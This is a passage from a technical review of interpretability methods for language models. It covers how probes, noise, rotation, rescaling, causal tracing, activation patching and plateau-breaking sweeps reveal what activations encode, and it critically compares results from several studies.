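The intervention that most improved accuracy made the model switch languages on about a fifth of the problems, so fewer of its answers were both correct and in the right language. The best intervention on this combined measure gained only 1.6 points, and the researchers had picked it using the same problems they scored it on. Changing only the prompt also raised accuracy. On nine of the languages, replacing the worked examples and answer cue with Chinese ones raised accuracy by 3.4 points and cut replies in the right language by 95 points. Editing the activations may therefore improve accuracy by pushing the model towards a language in which it does better, rather than by removing interference.

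### What null and positive results mean

The meaning of a removal experiment depends on what the retrained probes find.

| Retrained probes | Output hardly changes | Output changes more than under random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Still read the property | The network may be using what is left | The network uses something in the removed part, and may rely on the property more than the effect suggests |
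| At chance | The network probably does not need the property at this point | The network uses the property or something removed with it |

Removing the language subspaces left nearly perfect information about language in place, so unchanged behaviour would not have shown that the models ignore language. A null result is persuasive only if retrained probes, including nonlinear ones, fail on new inputs. The probes should also cover the other tokens and later layers from which the network could obtain the property. Even then, a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not find the information.

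Removing too much strengthens a null result, because the network worked without other content as well as the property, but it weakens a positive result, because losing the other content may have caused the effect. A more selective eraser helps with this problem, as does restoring the correct labels. Neither can fully separate two properties that nearly always occur together, so the safest claim in that case is that the network uses at least one of them.

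### Information left behind by noise

Retrained probes can also measure how much information remains after we add noise. We add a fresh random draw to every activation, train a probe on some of the noisy activations and test it on others. A frozen probe would understate what remains, because noise changes which units are most informative. If we add noise of variance 9 to the second unit in the two-unit example, the frozen probe still relies mostly on that unit and is right 65 percent of the time. A retrained probe shifts its weight to the first unit and is right 72 percent of the time.

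Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues describe V-information, a finer measure than accuracy. It is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of the best probe of a chosen kind, and it gives a lower bound on the total information about the property. A unit that is +1 or −1 with equal probability starts with 1 bit of information about the property. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves 0.49 bits, and a standard deviation of 2 leaves 0.16.

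Researchers can plot how well a retrained probe reads the property, along with the network's task performance, against the size of the noise. If performance collapses while the probe can still read the property easily, losing the property is unlikely to fully explain the collapse. The noise may have damaged other information or moved the activation to a state that later layers cannot process normally.

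## Adding noise, rotating and rescaling activations

Researchers who perturb an activation have to choose how far to move it and in which direction. Those who chose differently have reached different conclusions about the same network, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing the distance and direction used.

### Procedures and settings

The table lists the usual methods, where z is a vector of independent standard normal draws, r is the norm of the activation h, e is the unit vector h/r, and v is a random unit vector perpendicular to h.

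| Method | New activation | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | h + sz | Size s |
| Variance-scaled noise | h + c(σ₁z₁, σ₂z₂, …) | Multiple c of each unit's standard deviation σᵢ |
| Covariance-matched noise | h + cLz, where LLᵀ = S | Multiple c |
| Rotation at constant length | r(cos θ · e + sin θ · v) | Angle θ |
| Rescaling | αh | Factor α |
| Scrambling inside a subspace | h − Ph + URUᵀh | Subspace and rotation R |

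Isotropic noise with standard deviation s in each of n coordinates has a length of about s√n, so the same s moves a wide network's activations further than a narrow one's. It is useful to compare this length with the distance between the activations for two real inputs. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that early activations in GPT-2 small are typically about 56 long and about 40 apart. These activations have 768 coordinates, so noise with s = 1.44 moves one about as far as switching to another input would.

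In a space with this many dimensions, nearly all of the noise is at right angles to the activation. Noise of length 40 turns an activation of length 56 by about 36 degrees and lengthens it by 23 percent. The next normalisation step cancels the extra length. Adding isotropic noise to the whole residual stream therefore mostly rotates the activation in a random direction.

Covariance-matched noise has most of its variance in the directions along which real activations vary most. The matrix L comes from a Cholesky decomposition of the covariance matrix S, and estimating S takes many activations. With fewer activations than coordinates, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the noise has no component along them. Random points with matched covariance still differ from real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from 32,000 activations, and the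 model responded sooner to pushes towards real activations than to pushes towards matched random points.

To rotate an activation h of length r by an angle θ, one can draw a random vector, subtract its projection onto h and scale the result to a unit vector v. The rotated activation is cos(θ) h + r sin(θ) v, which lies a distance of 2r sin(θ/2) from h. This also rotates any constant offset in the activation. To avoid that, one can rotate only the deviation from the mean, h − μ, and then add μ back.

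Multiplying the whole residual stream h by α does not change the next module's output m, because the module's input is normalised. The stream becomes αh + m, which after normalisation is the same as h + m/α. Doubling the stream at one layer is therefore equivalent to halving everything that later layers write to it.

For scrambling, the columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the subspace, so Uᵀh lists the activation's coordinates within it. R is a random rotation of those coordinates. If R is the same for every input, scrambling destroys no information, because reversing R recovers the original. A retrained linear probe would do exactly as well as before, and later layers do badly only because they were trained on the unrotated coordinates. If R is redrawn for every input, the subspace keeps little information except the component's length. In a subspace of rank 1, scrambling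 can only change the coordinate's sign.

Adding noise at several tokens also requires choosing whether to draw it independently for each token or use the same draw for all of them. Independent draws partly cancel when an attention module averages over the tokens, while a shared draw does not.

### Causal tracing

The best-known use of noise in language models is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where a model recalls facts. They added the noise to the embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream starts. The procedure has four steps:

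1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one token and layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Measure how much of the right answer's probability returns, then repeat for other tokens and layers.

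The noise only creates a damaged baseline. Restoring one clean activation then tests whether that activation is enough to bring back part of the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token.

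They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With noise of only one standard deviation, the model lost so little accuracy that there was almost nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even slightly less noise than the original setting can let the model recover the right answer. Studies therefore need to report the accuracy drop in step 2 along with the restoration.

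Meng and colleagues also tried noise drawn uniformly between −3 and +3 standard deviations, and got smaller effects. The effects may have been smaller because this noise has a standard deviation only 1.7 times that of the embeddings. Their covariance-matched noise had about the same total variance as the isotropic noise that was too weak, but it did enough damage for tracing. Noise along the directions in which embeddings vary seems to do more harm than the same amount spread evenly. However, the matched noise also had a nonzero mean, which shifted every embedding by the same vector and may explain part of the difference.

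Noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings probably still leaves the subject identifiable. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates. If these were independent with standard deviation σ, two embeddings would typically be about 57σ apart. To move one embedding closer to the other than to its original position, the noise would have to exceed 28σ along the line between them, which is about nine times its standard deviation in any one direction. Similar words have closer embeddings, but this leaves a wide margin. The noise therefore mainly disrupts how the model processes the subject, rather than removing the information needed to identify it.

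Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had largely stopped using this kind of noise, but some still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four models, it finds an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks. It selects layers using one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against picking layers that stand out by chance. Both papers set the noise at three standard deviations, but the first measures the standard deviation over subject tokens and the second over the whole embedding matrix,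 so the amount of noise can differ.

### Noise compared with real alternative tokens

Researchers can swap the subject for another real one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, as in the original study, but the peak was hardly visible with real alternatives. Depending on the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

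The two methods also measure different things. Both landmarks are buildings in European cities, so swapping one for the other preserves that information, and restoring an activation can bring back only what distinguishes the two landmarks. Noise disrupts both the shared and the distinguishing information. The results should therefore differ somewhat, and Zhang and Nanda do not call the peak an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper peak.

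Zhang and Nanda found stronger signs of a problem in GPT-2 small's name-completion task, in which the model must finish "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified the attention heads (separate units within an attention module) that produce "Mary". Zhang and Nanda damaged the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results when the effect is measured by the probability of the right answer.

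| Role of the heads | Number known | Found with noise | Found with a real name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a name to the output | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Detect a repeated name | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lower the right answer's score | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the logit difference, the counts for noise and for real names differed by only one head, so the choice of measure caused much of the disagreement. As the last row shows, changing the name left the original answer with an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head cannot lower a probability below zero, so its effect could barely reach the cutoff of about −0.027. Noise left the answer with a probability of 0.13, so restoring a harmful head could lower it further.

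Other evidence suggests that noise disrupts the heads themselves. On intact prompts, the heads that copy names put 58 percent of their attention on "Mary". After the swap, they correctly attended to the other name in much the same way. With noise, they put 26 percent on one name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the four heads that normally direct them recovered the whole logit difference after the swap, but only 49 percent of it after noise. Noise also made a head that helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda regard this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model in states it does not normally reach, and they recommend using a real alternative when a suitable one has the same number of tokens.

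The choice of tokens also mattered, since nearly every method found all three name-copying heads when the first "John" and "Mary" were damaged instead of the second "John". In the factual task, the evidence that the subject's last token is important also depended on the measure. With noise, the restoration effects at that token added up to 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times by logit difference. Restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so such a peak reflects the combined effect of the whole group of layers, not the effect of the middle layer alone.

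### Changing direction and changing length

Comparing rotation with rescaling separates the effects of direction and length. The two should move the activation equally far, or the result will partly reflect size. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched them with these formulas, where D is the chosen distance:

α = 1 ± D/r

θ = arccos(1 − D²/(2r²))

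The activation h = (2, 1, 2) has length 3, so multiplying it by 4/3 or 2/3, or rotating it by about 19 degrees, moves it a distance of 1.

The experiment perturbed the activations of every token at layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer model Pythia-410M, where activation vectors typically have a length of 15 to 25. It measured the loss on 281 sentences, and grammatical accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject. The model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the model scored 89.5 percent without perturbation.

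| Distance | Loss increase, length changed | Loss increase, direction changed | Grammar drop, length changed | Grammar drop, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

At the smallest distance, changing an activation's direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing its length. The ratio fell to 1.4 at a distance of 20, as both kinds of damage approached a ceiling. But changing length reduced grammatical accuracy more at every distance in the table, so which change appears more damaging depends on the metric.

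At a distance of 5, rotation multiplied the model's perplexity by more than 40, yet the model still chose the right verb form in 87.9 percent of pairs. One reason may be that the sentences in a pair share nearly all their words. Damage that lowers the probability of both equally does not change which one scores higher.

This also makes the grammar test sensitive to whether the activations are lengthened or shortened, which Vardhan and Teja chose at random. If the activations are lengthened for one sentence of a pair and shortened for the other, the test compares the outputs of two differently damaged networks, and accuracy can fall even if both can still process grammar. Using the same choice for both sentences would rule this out. Their own explanation is that an activation's length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's structure. The correlation they found was only 0.14, which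 accounts for about 2 percent of the variance, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Rotation and rescaling also moved the activations equally far only at the start. At a setting of 5, by layer 15 the rotated activations were 35.9 from their original positions and the rescaled ones 12.7. Some of the gap in loss therefore reflects rotation's larger disturbance in later layers. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge this but also treat the faster growth as a finding about how the network handles direction. When they put back the attention outputs from an undamaged run, they recovered 28.4 percent of the loss increase from rotation and 15.2 percent from rescaling. Putting back the normalisation outputs recovered 13.7 percent for rotation and 29.9 percent for rescaling.

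The ranking depends on the model as well. At a distance of 2, changing direction raised the loss 23 times as much as changing length in Pythia-410M, 57 times in Pythia-1.4B and 33 times in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, changing length raised the loss about five times as much as changing direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is TinyLlama's different normalisation method, RMSNorm. But both methods cancel a rescaling of the whole activation, so the difference between them doesn't obviously explain the result. The same distance may also be a much larger share of a TinyLlama activation's length. Shortening an activation by more than its length reverses its direction, which could happen in Pythia-410M too at a distance of 20. Setting the distance as a fraction of each activation's length would avoid both problems.

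### Scrambling compared with halving

Guda compared direction and length within parts of the residual stream in ten instruction-tuned models. He first set aside the direction that raises the predicted token's logit. He then took the few directions along which prompts differed most (the top group) and the next few (the second group). On this experiment's prompts, the top group averaged about 4 directions and the second about 10. The remainder contained more than 99 percent of the dimensions, with little variance in each.

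At one early layer, he either halved each part or scrambled it while keeping its length. He scrambled the remainder by shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs. The table shows the average KL divergence of the next-token prediction.

| Part | Scrambled | Halved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2.846 | 0.047 | 61 |
| Top group | 0.052 | 0.010 | 5 |
| Second group | 0.038 | 0.005 | 8 |

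Guda concludes that the direction of the remainder matters far more than its length. But scrambling the direction moves the remainder about 2.8 times as far as halving the length does. A scrambled vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the original, so it lies about 1.41 times the original's length away, while halving moves the vector by only half its length. If KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, as it does for small changes, this accounts for a factor of 8 in the difference in KL divergence and leaves a factor of about 7.6 to explain.

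Distance alone could explain the whole gap for the two small groups, and only the remainder shows a clear excess over what distance predicts. Scrambling turned the top group by about 102 degrees and the second by about 80, so a quadratic response predicts ratios of roughly 10 and 7. The measured ratios were 5 and 8, and the underlying averages varied a good deal between models.

Part of that excess may come from normalisation. The remainder probably holds most of the stream's length, since it keeps the average activation and nearly all the dimensions. Halving it is therefore close to halving the whole stream, which hardly affects the next module. Scrambling also moves constant offsets to other coordinates, and later layers may depend on those offsets. Scrambling only the deviation from the average would leave the offsets in place and so separate the two effects. Rotating the remainder by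 about 29 degrees would move it as far as halving does, allowing a fair comparison between changes in direction and changes in length.

In a second experiment, Guda applied the same interventions once at the start of a response and let the models write 64 tokens. Scrambling the remainder left 6.1 percent of responses identical to the originals, while halving it left 38.8 percent. Few responses broke down in either case. Most of those that changed after scrambling were coherent rewordings, and only 2.5 percent of all responses were failures. The shuffle was fixed and therefore reversible, so the activations still contained all the original information, and the models could evidently still use much of it.

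### Rotating a subspace at every step

Later layers largely undo a single rotation of a small subspace, so Guda also rotated the subspaces about 70 percent of the way through each network at every step of text generation. He used one fixed random rotation per subspace and prompted the models with 80 story openings. The top and second groups now had ranks of 12 and 16. He added a third group, the 33 to 51 directions with the most variance in the remainder, and a random subspace of rank 12 as a control. He compared each response with the intact model's.

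| Rotated subspace | Tokens before first difference | Essentially the same response | Different kind of response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group | 1.2 | 1.7% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| Second group | 5.6 | 10.1% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Third group | 6.5 | 12.2% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | Later than the others | 67.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The remaining responses kept the same form but changed in content. When the top group was rotated, a model might comment on how to write the story instead of continuing it. When the second or third group was rotated, it usually continued the story but with different events. In all ten models, the first difference appeared earlier for the top group than for the second, by 4.5 tokens on average.

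Guda describes the second and third groups as statistically indistinguishable. The average difference was 0.9 tokens, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.4 to 3.2, so the true difference could still be two or three tokens.

The control subspace has the same rank as the top group but holds a different share of the activation. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random subspace of rank 12 holds about 0.3 percent of an activation's squared length on average, so rotating it at random moves the activation by about 8 percent of its length. The top group contains the directions of greatest variance, so rotating it probably moves the activation further. The comparison shows that rotating the top group does more damage than rotating 12 random directions, but it does not show that the model is more sensitive to movements of the same size in the top group. Rotating the random directions also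 did some damage, changing about a third of the responses.

The most destructive rotation targeted the directions along which the remainder changes most from one token to the next. Rotating 64 of these, or 10 in one model, made 92.3 percent of responses fail, and in six of the ten models every response failed. These directions seem to matter much more for writing coherent text than the directions that distinguish prompts. However, the random control had a rank of only 12, so a better comparison would rotate a random subspace of rank 64 and move the activation equally far.

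### Removing a feature and doubling it

Removing a sparse autoencoder feature shifts the activation by the same distance as doubling it, but in the opposite direction. For small shifts, KL divergence depends only on the square of the shift, so removing and doubling the feature should produce equal KL divergence.

Giglemiani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jack Lindsey in which removing a feature affected the model's performance significantly more than doubling it did. Merely weakening a feature changed the output distribution almost as much as removing it. If the effect grew with the square of the change, halving a feature would have only a quarter of the effect of removing it.

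If a later layer applies a threshold, weakening a feature can have an effect even when amplifying it has none. Suppose a feature normally has strength 1, and a later unit outputs 1 if the strength is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Removing or halving the feature switches the unit off, while doubling it changes nothing. Someone who only amplified the feature would conclude that the network ignores it. A rescaling experiment should therefore use factors both below and above 1, with the results reported separately, because averaging them could hide a strong effect on one side.

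## Varying the size and direction of a perturbation

A threshold in a later layer also makes the result depend on how far the researcher moves the activation. Suppose pushes along one direction have no effect until they reach length 10, and pushes along another have none until length 40. Both directions look unimportant in a test at length 5 and important in a test at length 50. A single removal or noise level measures the effect at only one size, but a sweep finds both thresholds by increasing the push in small steps and recording the effect at each step.

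### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the last token's activation after the first layer of GPT-2 small and rotated it in random directions. The KL divergence of the next-token prediction barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations, the prediction began to change immediately. The plateau, where perturbations barely affect the prediction, therefore surrounds activations that the network produces on real text rather than every point in the space.

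Isotropic noise with s = 1 rotates an early activation in GPT-2 small by about 26 degrees, well inside the plateau where the prediction barely changes. A researcher who tried only that amount of noise might wrongly conclude that the prediction hardly depends on the activation.

At the edge of a plateau, the output changes quickly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an early activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For two prompts about a house, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in", the model's final state stayed near its starting point, jumped, and then stayed near its end point. The researchers call these plateaus stable regions. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state moved at a steady rate, and they infer that both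 activations lie in the same stable region.

They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had none. The regions are much larger than the small cells within which a network's units keep the same on-off pattern. Along a path that crossed one region boundary, hundreds or thousands of units switched sign. Gemma was an exception among the model families they tested, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

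Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the plateaus to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. When they froze every MLP's output at its average over the path, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. Plateaus were also nearly unchanged in a version of the model without layer normalisation, though its developers had fine-tuned it from a normalised model. Each layer flattens the curve a little more, so plateaus are clearest when many layers separate the edit from the measurement, and may not appear when the edit is near the output.

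A gradient measures the slope at the starting point, not the distance to the plateau's edge. The slope on a plateau is low but not zero, so it still helps predict a perturbation's effect. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of a perturbation on GPT-2's loss varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the perturbation's direction. Length alone predicted the effect weakly. The gradient predicted it better, especially for small perturbations and at later layers.

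### Rotating an activation step by step

The usual sweep uses the constant-length rotation described earlier, but turns the activation a towards a candidate direction instead of a random one:

a(t) = cos(t) a + sin(t) |a| d

Here t is the angle, |a| is the length of a, and d is the part of the candidate direction at right angles to a, rescaled to length 1. For a = (2, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), d = (0.21, 0.78, −0.60). Rotating a by 20 degrees toward d gives (2.09, 1.74, 1.27), which still has length 3.

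The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect activations at an early layer from ordinary prompts.
2. Rotate each activation towards the direction in small steps, and run the rest of the model at every step.
3. Measure how far the state at a late layer has moved from its value in the unedited run. The KL divergence of the output can serve instead.
4. Record the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold.

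Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) call the result the plateau-breaking angle. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions they compared, at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction. The curve has already left the plateau by that point, so the angle depends on both the plateau's width and the slope beyond it.

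The curves for individual inputs are worth examining before averaging them. If the curve rises abruptly at 20 degrees for half the inputs and at 60 degrees for the other half, the average rises in two steps, even though each individual curve rises in only one.

### Choosing baseline directions

A breaking angle means little without the angles for comparison directions. The table lists the main choices.

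| Baseline | How to make it | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw every coordinate independently from one normal distribution | Moving the activation at all |
| Principal components | Run PCA on activations from ordinary text | High variance |
| Covariance-matched difference | Subtract one random vector with the covariance of real activations from another | The overall spread of activations |
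| Random difference | Subtract the activations for unrelated inputs, and average as many differences as went into the candidate | The spread, and the way the candidate was made |

Isotropic directions are the weakest baseline, because the network responds less to them than to almost any others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions about as much as a covariance-matched perturbation of the same length, although the comparison varied by layer. Earlier work had compared the reconstructions with isotropic perturbations of equal length, which changed the predictions far less, so the larger effect of the reconstructions had looked like a defect of the autoencoders.

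Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the 2024 plateau experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that the output changed sooner when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than when they pushed it towards a random one. Both pushes ran from the original activation to a target, so both subtracted part of the original. When Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, the effect was smaller, and real and covariance-matched differences were almost equally damaging. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions. Rotation avoids this flaw because it uses only the part of a direction at right angles to a, so every rotation by the same angle shrinks the original activation by the same factor, cos(t).

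The same study shows why it is useful to measure the whole curve of effect against perturbation length. Some sparse autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output rather than the activation. The effect of pushes along their reconstruction errors was small up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The relation between an autoencoder's sparsity and the damage also reversed between short and long pushes, so a test at a single length could have supported either conclusion, depending on the length chosen.

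### Testing two directions at once

A network can be highly sensitive to a direction that it doesn't treat as a feature, because the direction overlaps with several features or because the network is sensitive to everything in that part of the space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a test that compares two candidate directions with mixtures of them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim start from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Theoretical work predicts that a network computing with such features has to suppress this interference while still responding to real features. A push along one feature direction should then have more effect than an equally large push spread over several. They call this feature-specific error correction.

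They model the response to a perturbation as

R = F(w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the perturbation's components along the two directions, the weights w₁ and w₂ describe how sensitive the network is to each, and F converts the sum into a distance at the late layer. The exponent p determines how the network responds to mixtures of the two directions.

When p = 2, no set of directions can all be more sensitive than their mixtures. Suppose two directions have weights 1 and 0.25. A push of length 1 gives a sum of 1 along the first and 0.25 along the second. An even mixture of the same length has a component of 0.71 along each, so its sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is higher than the sum along the second direction. If the weights are equal, every direction in the plane gives the same sum. In the full space, the response depends on a matrix that has at most as many independent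 sensitive directions as the space has dimensions. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the network cannot be especially sensitive to all of them. An exponent above 2 removes this limit, because splitting a push between two directions then makes the sum smaller.

To measure p, the researchers find the breaking angles α₁ and α₂ for the two directions separately, and then the angle α for a range of mixtures. If φ is 0 for the first direction alone, 45 degrees for an even mixture and 90 degrees for the second direction alone, the model predicts

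(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

They choose the p that fits the measured angles best. When both directions break the plateau at the same angle, the equation for an even mixture simplifies to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin α₁

The table shows how far the even mixture has to go to break the plateau. The last column is based on the assumption that each direction alone breaks it at 20 degrees.

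| p | Push needed, relative to one direction | Breaking angle of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 20.0° |
| 2.3 | 1.046 | 21.0° |
| 2.4 | 1.059 | 21.2° |
| 3 | 1.122 | 22.6° |
| No upper limit | 1.414 | 28.9° |

At p = 2.4, an even mixture needs a push about 6 percent larger than at p = 2, which here amounts to 1.2 degrees. In the last row, each direction has an independent threshold, and the plateau breaks only when one component reaches its threshold alone. An exponent of 2.4 is much closer to the case with no privileged directions than to the last row. Because the difference from p = 2 is so small, a single pair of directions is weak evidence, and the sweep needs fine steps.

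### Results in six language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the response at layer 40, taking the median over 30 short prompts. Their main candidates were contrastive directions, the differences between the mean activations of matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages, 33 in total. Since the test needs two perpendicular directions, they kept only the 318 pairs that were already nearly perpendicular.

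The other candidates were features from a sparse autoencoder and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for the perturbations that most change a later layer's activations.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
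| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The comparison with random differences is the most convincing, because those directions are also averages of 30 differences between activations and lack only a shared concept. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with the intervals of all three controls.

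The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It still held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the prompts or the measure of the response, and when they added the direction instead of rotating towards it. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. When they gradually turned 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

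The design is limited because its mixtures always add the two directions with positive weights. If the late-layer effects of two directions partly cancel, their mixture needs a larger push even when p is really 2. In an even mixture, a correlation of only −0.11 between the two effects would make an exponent of 2 look like 2.4. Reversing one direction would reveal this, because the effects would then reinforce each other and the fitted exponent would drop below 2. It seems unlikely that most of 318 pairs of such different concepts partly cancel, but the test would be easy to add.

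### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also applied the test to a small network whose features they knew. Its input is a list of features, two of them switched on, with random noise added. The network has to return the list without the noise, using 1,024 neurons for 4, 8 or 16 times as many features.

The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, and it was highest for the network with the most features per neuron. In the network with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at pushes of about 4.1 and 4.3 along two single features, 4.70 along their even mixture and 5.93 along random directions. The mixture therefore needed a push about 12 percent larger than a single feature did, which matches an exponent of about 3 in the table above.

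As the researchers rotated the directions away from the true features, the exponent fell towards 2. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it had already fallen to between 2.3 and 2.6, the range they had measured for contrastive directions in language models. They conclude that the true features of language models may have higher exponents than the imperfect candidates they tested.

The toy model shows that the test can detect privileged directions when they exist, but not that language models work the same way. The network's weights are random apart from two tuned scale factors, and its neurons apply tanh³, which is almost flat near zero. The network therefore suppresses small inputs by design, whereas a language model would have to learn to do so. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also put little weight on the exact exponents.

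### When sparse-autoencoder directions look random

A preliminary study posted on a forum in March 2026 seems to contradict the result for sparse autoencoders. It rotated early activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models towards contrastive directions, such as English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female. These directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random differences did. In most cases, sparse-autoencoder directions needed about as large a rotation as random ones, whether the features were strongly active on the prompt or chosen at random.

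The two results can both hold because they come from different measurements. The forum study compared the breaking angles directly, and these measure how sensitive the network is to each direction. The exponent test divides each direction's angle by its own threshold before comparing it with mixtures, which removes differences in sensitivity. For example, the exponent is 2.4 for a pair of directions that each break the plateau at 20 degrees separately and at 21.2 degrees when mixed evenly. It is also 2.4 for a pair that breaks it at 60 degrees separately and 66.6 degrees when mixed. The second pair could look just like random directions in a plot of sensitivity.

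The studies also used different features. The exponent test used one autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and took the 33 features most active across 10,000 short texts. These may be closer to directions the model uses than the features in the forum study, which came from several models and mostly depended on the prompt. Lee and Heimersheim had already found that the comparison depends on the autoencoder. In GPT-2 small, features from sparser autoencoders, which describe each activation with fewer features, had more effect on the output. Some had more effect than covariance-matched directions, and some had less. They add in a forum version of that study (2024) that features from sparser autoencoders may simply line up better with high-variance directions.

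Neither measure is enough to identify a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent, but in their early results they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 may be necessary for a feature, but it does not seem to be sufficient.

### Error correction and other explanations

Plateaus by themselves are weak evidence for error correction in superposition. A model that predicts text well has to give similar predictions in slightly different contexts, so training should make it insensitive to small changes around real activations even without error correction. Random perturbations would also have little effect on any network that reads information from a limited number of directions, because a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

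An exponent above 2 is harder to explain this way, because a network that responded smoothly to the overall size of a perturbation would give an exponent of 2. The higher exponent suggests that separate directions have something like separate thresholds. But a network could have these without superposition, for instance if it stored a few features at right angles and suppressed small values of each. In the forum version of their paper (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they cannot show directly that language models compute in superposition. They argue only that such computation would require the kind of error correction they found evidence for.

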